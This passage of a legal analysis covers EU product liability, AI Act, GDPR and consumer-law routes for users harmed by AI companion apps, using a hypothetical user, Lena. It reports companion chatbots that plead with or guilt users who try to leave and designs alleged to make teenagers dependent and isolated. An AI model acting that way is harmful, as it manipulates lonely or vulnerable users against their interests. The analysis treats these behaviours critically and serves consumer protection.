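For a small companion company, then, the maximum fine is much larger under the GDPR than under the AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation, even though those bans are meant to carry the Act's heaviest penalties. When setting the actual fine under the AI Act, an authority also considers how many people the breach affected, how badly it harmed them, what the company gained, whether it acted deliberately and whether it cooperated. Italy's €5 million fine on Luka shows that data protection authorities do fine companion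 companies, though the money goes to the state, not to users.

### Software as a defective product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. It makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, including software used through the cloud or for free, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

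Information isn't a product, however, and companies will probably use that as a defence. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A companion company could compare its chatbot's replies to that advice, but the comparison is weak because the newspaper printed the same words for everyone, while a companion's software composes each reply in response to what one user has just told it. The directive's recitals also make a manufacturer liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The directive is too new for courts to have settled the point.

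The directive covers only certain kinds of damage. One is personal injury, which includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the recitals, this means damage that a doctor has certified, that affects the person's general health and that could require treatment. Severe depression would normally qualify, but loneliness, a lost friendship or a habit of staying up too late would not. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves, so users can't rely on the directive just to recover a subscription fee.

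A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public may expect or as the law requires. A court considers how the company presented the product, how people foreseeably use it, and the specific needs of the users it is meant for. An app sold to lonely people therefore has to be reasonably safe for lonely people. Adding a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. Evidence that a competitor such as Flourish doesn't manipulate users when they say goodbye would help a claimant, but it wouldn't prove a defect by itself.

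### Disclosure and presumptions

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps them in two ways.

Once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The company may have to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for evidence from the claimant. A bereaved user who sues over depression will probably be asked about her medical history, her messages to friends and how she was sleeping before she subscribed.

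The court must also presume certain facts unless the company disproves them:

- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
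- It presumes a defect, a causal link or both if proving them is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant has shown that they are likely.

The last presumption suits chatbots best. According to the recitals, machine learning is an example of complexity, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works. The safety-rule presumption is less useful. Article 5 of the AI Act might count as a safety rule, but someone who could prove a breach of it would already have proved most of her case. The KIDS Act's ban on designs likely to make minors dependent would help more if it became law, because a claimant could prove a breach without first proving harm.

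A company can defend itself by showing that even the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. This would be hard to argue about messages that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, which researchers documented in 2025, and easier to argue about a subtle effect of an app mirroring its user for a year. A company usually can't escape liability by saying that the defect appeared only after release, because it still controls the software through updates. But it can ask the court to reduce the damages if the user was partly at fault. Using the app for two hours a night might look like the user's own choice, but less so if the defect is that the app makes it hard to stop.

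A claimant generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU, but a foreign app may have neither. An app store could be liable if it presents the app so that an average consumer would think the store supplies it, and doesn't name a responsible company in the EU within a month of her request.

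### Which countries are ready, and which apps are covered

Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 states, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished their national laws. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along among the states with drafts. Germany's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), was already in parliament. More states have probably finished since then, but all 27 are unlikely to meet the deadline, so an assessor has to check the country concerned.

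A user in a state that is late in transposing the directive generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the user might have a claim against the state. National laws will differ even after every state has transposed the directive. Finland will not allow the defence based on the state of knowledge, and the rules on compensation for pain and suffering remain national. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden also proposed a test that is easier to meet than "excessive difficulties", but the directive may not permit an easier test.

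The start date matters more for Lena. The European Union corrected it in May 2026, and the new directive now applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Lena's app is older, so it falls under the 1985 law, and lawyers have long disputed whether that law covers software. A later update could bring the app under the new directive if it substantially changes the product. Turning a general assistant into a romantic partner might be such a change, but a routine update would not. It is also unclear whether an app released in 2025 counts as "placed on the market" in 2025 or 2027 for a customer who signs up in 2027.

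### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *EU AI Liability Directive*, the text of the proposal, aimed to harmonise only the rules on the burden of proof in fault-based claims. Such claims arise under national law when someone's carelessness causes harm, and they can cover losses that product liability leaves out. Without the directive, national rules of proof alone govern claims by users who lost money without being injured or whose distress no doctor would certify, and claims against businesses that use a companion carelessly but didn't make it.

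Companion users did lose something, but less than the debate suggests. The proposal's disclosure rules would have covered only high-risk AI systems, which most companions are not. Its main presumption was that the company's fault had caused the system's output, so a user would still have had to prove that the output harmed her. That is usually the hardest part of a case about a companion.

Parliament debated in October 2026 whether to bring the rules back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba, who called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Green Kim van Sparrentak, who wants liability to cover testing and development too. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, but the Act doesn't compensate anyone. She could have made a better case by citing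 the new Product Liability Directive, which already covers most serious injuries. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses with the Socialist member Brando Benifei how to divide responsibility among the companies behind one AI system. For example, an app company may write the character's instructions while another firm supplies the model that generates the replies.

### Getting hold of the evidence

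Almost all the evidence about a companion comes from private conversations, and the company holds the fullest copy. The best way for a user to get it is an access request under the GDPR. The company normally has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. Lena should ask for her messages and the app's replies with dates and times, the saved notes, any conclusions about her health, and the names of everyone who received her data. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient wanted his records in order to sue his dentist, and the Court of Justice held that he was entitled to a first copy free of charge without giving a reason. The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection, and companies might use that against future claimants.

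She should make this request before she deletes her account. Many upset users would delete the account first and destroy their best evidence. She can also tell the company in writing that she needs the data for a legal claim and ask it to keep the data but not otherwise use it.

An access request won't get Lena the hidden instructions, the design documents or figures about other customers, so she needs a court order or an authority's investigation for those. The most valuable document may be the record of an experiment the company ran. Suppose it showed 5,000 randomly chosen customers a neutral cancellation screen and another 5,000 a plea to stay, and that 8% of the first group stayed and 11% of the second. The plea then kept about 150 customers, who paid €10,500 between them. This would be better evidence about renewals than any of the published studies, none of which measured them. It still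 wouldn't show that Lena was one of the 150, since 550 people in her group stayed and 400 of them would probably have stayed anyway. A consumer organisation suing for the whole group has less need to identify the 150, which is another reason collective action suits this kind of harm.

Models also change, so a tester who signs up in December may be talking to a different model from the one that sent Lena pleading messages in spring. A test that finds no manipulation therefore doesn't rule it out in the older version. The company's dated records of models, instructions and updates can show what was running when Lena used the service. If the company has deleted the old model, the presumption for failing to disclose evidence may not help, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has. National rules on destroying evidence may help instead. A user who suspects a problem should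 take screenshots early, in case the company's evidence is no longer available.

### Other causes in the user's life

Suppose Lena develops severe depression after renewing, as in the variation considered under the AI Act. The company will argue that grief caused it. Chat logs can show what the app said and how her mood changed, but people also write more when they feel worse, so frequent late-night messages are consistent with either cause. Dated records help to distinguish the two. Her medical records from before she subscribed provide a baseline, and her phone's screen-time figures show when her use increased. If her sleep got worse after the app began sending messages at midnight and improved during a fortnight without it, the app becomes a more likely cause. Her psychiatrist should record these changes as they happen, because an account written for a trial two years later will carry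 less weight.

Population studies compare how common an illness is among users and similar non-users. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 bereaved people who don't use a companion develop depression within a year, compared with 15 of every 100 who use one for two hours a night. If the groups are otherwise alike, the app accounts for 5 of those 15 cases, so the chance that any one of the 15 people would have stayed well without it is only about a third. The rate among users would have to exceed 20 in 100, more than double the rate among non-users, before these figures alone made the app the more likely explanation. The trials so far have found average effects close to zero over a few weeks, far short of a doubling, though they tested much lighter use.

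Claimants don't always need such a study. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a man had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court of Justice held that a national court could still find a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing and the lack of any family history. The national court could not, however, treat a fixed list of such facts as automatic proof. A companion user who had no earlier depression and whose decline can be clearly dated could argue in the same way. A recent bereavement would weaken that argument considerably, because it is an obvious alternative cause with almost the same timing.

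### What the US lawsuits show about proof

The best-known cases come from the United States. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's operator in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC list several later suits in which other families allege that the app isolated teenagers from friends and relatives, made them dependent and exposed them to sexual content.

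In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design. The judge had to decide only whether her claims were legally plausible, not whether the app had caused the death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided causation in those cases, and the settlements aren't evidence of it.

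*Raine v. OpenAI* shows both the strength and the limits of chat logs as evidence. The parents of a 16-year-old brought the case in August 2025 after finding months of conversations about suicide. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's own software had flagged hundreds of messages. OpenAI, relying on the same log, answered that the boy had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. These internal flags make it much harder for the company to say that it couldn't have known, but they don't establish what would have happened without the chatbot.

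### What a company can show in its defence

A company that wants to rely on the preventive measures in paragraph 95 of the European Commission's guidelines, such as clear information and user controls, needs dated records. A policy document written after a complaint is very weak evidence. For a companion, the records would include pre-release tests of how it handles goodbyes, the changes that followed, complaints about dependence and how staff responded, and users' settings on the day in question.

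How much such records help depends on the legal route. Under the AI Act, the company can use them to show that manipulation was incidental or that it took reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and they can reduce a fine. In a claim for GDPR damages, the company has to prove that it was not responsible for the breach. In a product liability case, taking care is not a defence in itself, so the company's safety measures matter only if they made the app safer. A pop-up suggesting a break that 98% of users dismiss probably did not make it safer.

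Testing also carries a risk for the company. If it finds that its app responds to 20% of goodbyes by pleading with the user to stay, and changes nothing, its own report becomes the best evidence against it. That gives some lawyers a reason to advise against testing. This is bad advice under the AI Act, because choosing not to look for harm is no defence.

### Ranking the routes for Lena

1. **Data protection complaint.** This is free and requires no proof of harm. If she ticked only one box at sign-up, the company had no valid consent to keep the record of her panic attacks. She can send the access request first and use the reply in every other route. A damages claim is possible but would probably bring in too little to justify a lawyer.
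2. **Consumer complaint.** The sum is small and the plea is well documented, but a single plea above a working cancel button may not be unfair. She should ask the company for the €70, then try a free dispute resolution service or a small claims court, and send a copy to the consumer authority.
3. **Collective action.** This could achieve the most, including refunds and an end to the pleas for everyone. It ranks third only because she can't start it. She can offer her file to a consumer organisation, which may be interested if other customers send in the same sentence.
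4. **AI Act complaint.** It is worth a letter, since the authority can look beyond her case, but on the present facts she can't show significant harm. Even if she succeeded, she would get no money.
5. **Product liability claim.** She has no medically certified injury, and the app came out before the new directive applied. A claim now would probably cost her more than she could win.

If she had the severe depression and four months off work, she would still send the access request first. The product liability claim would come second, provided the new directive covered her app, and could be worth far more than all the others.
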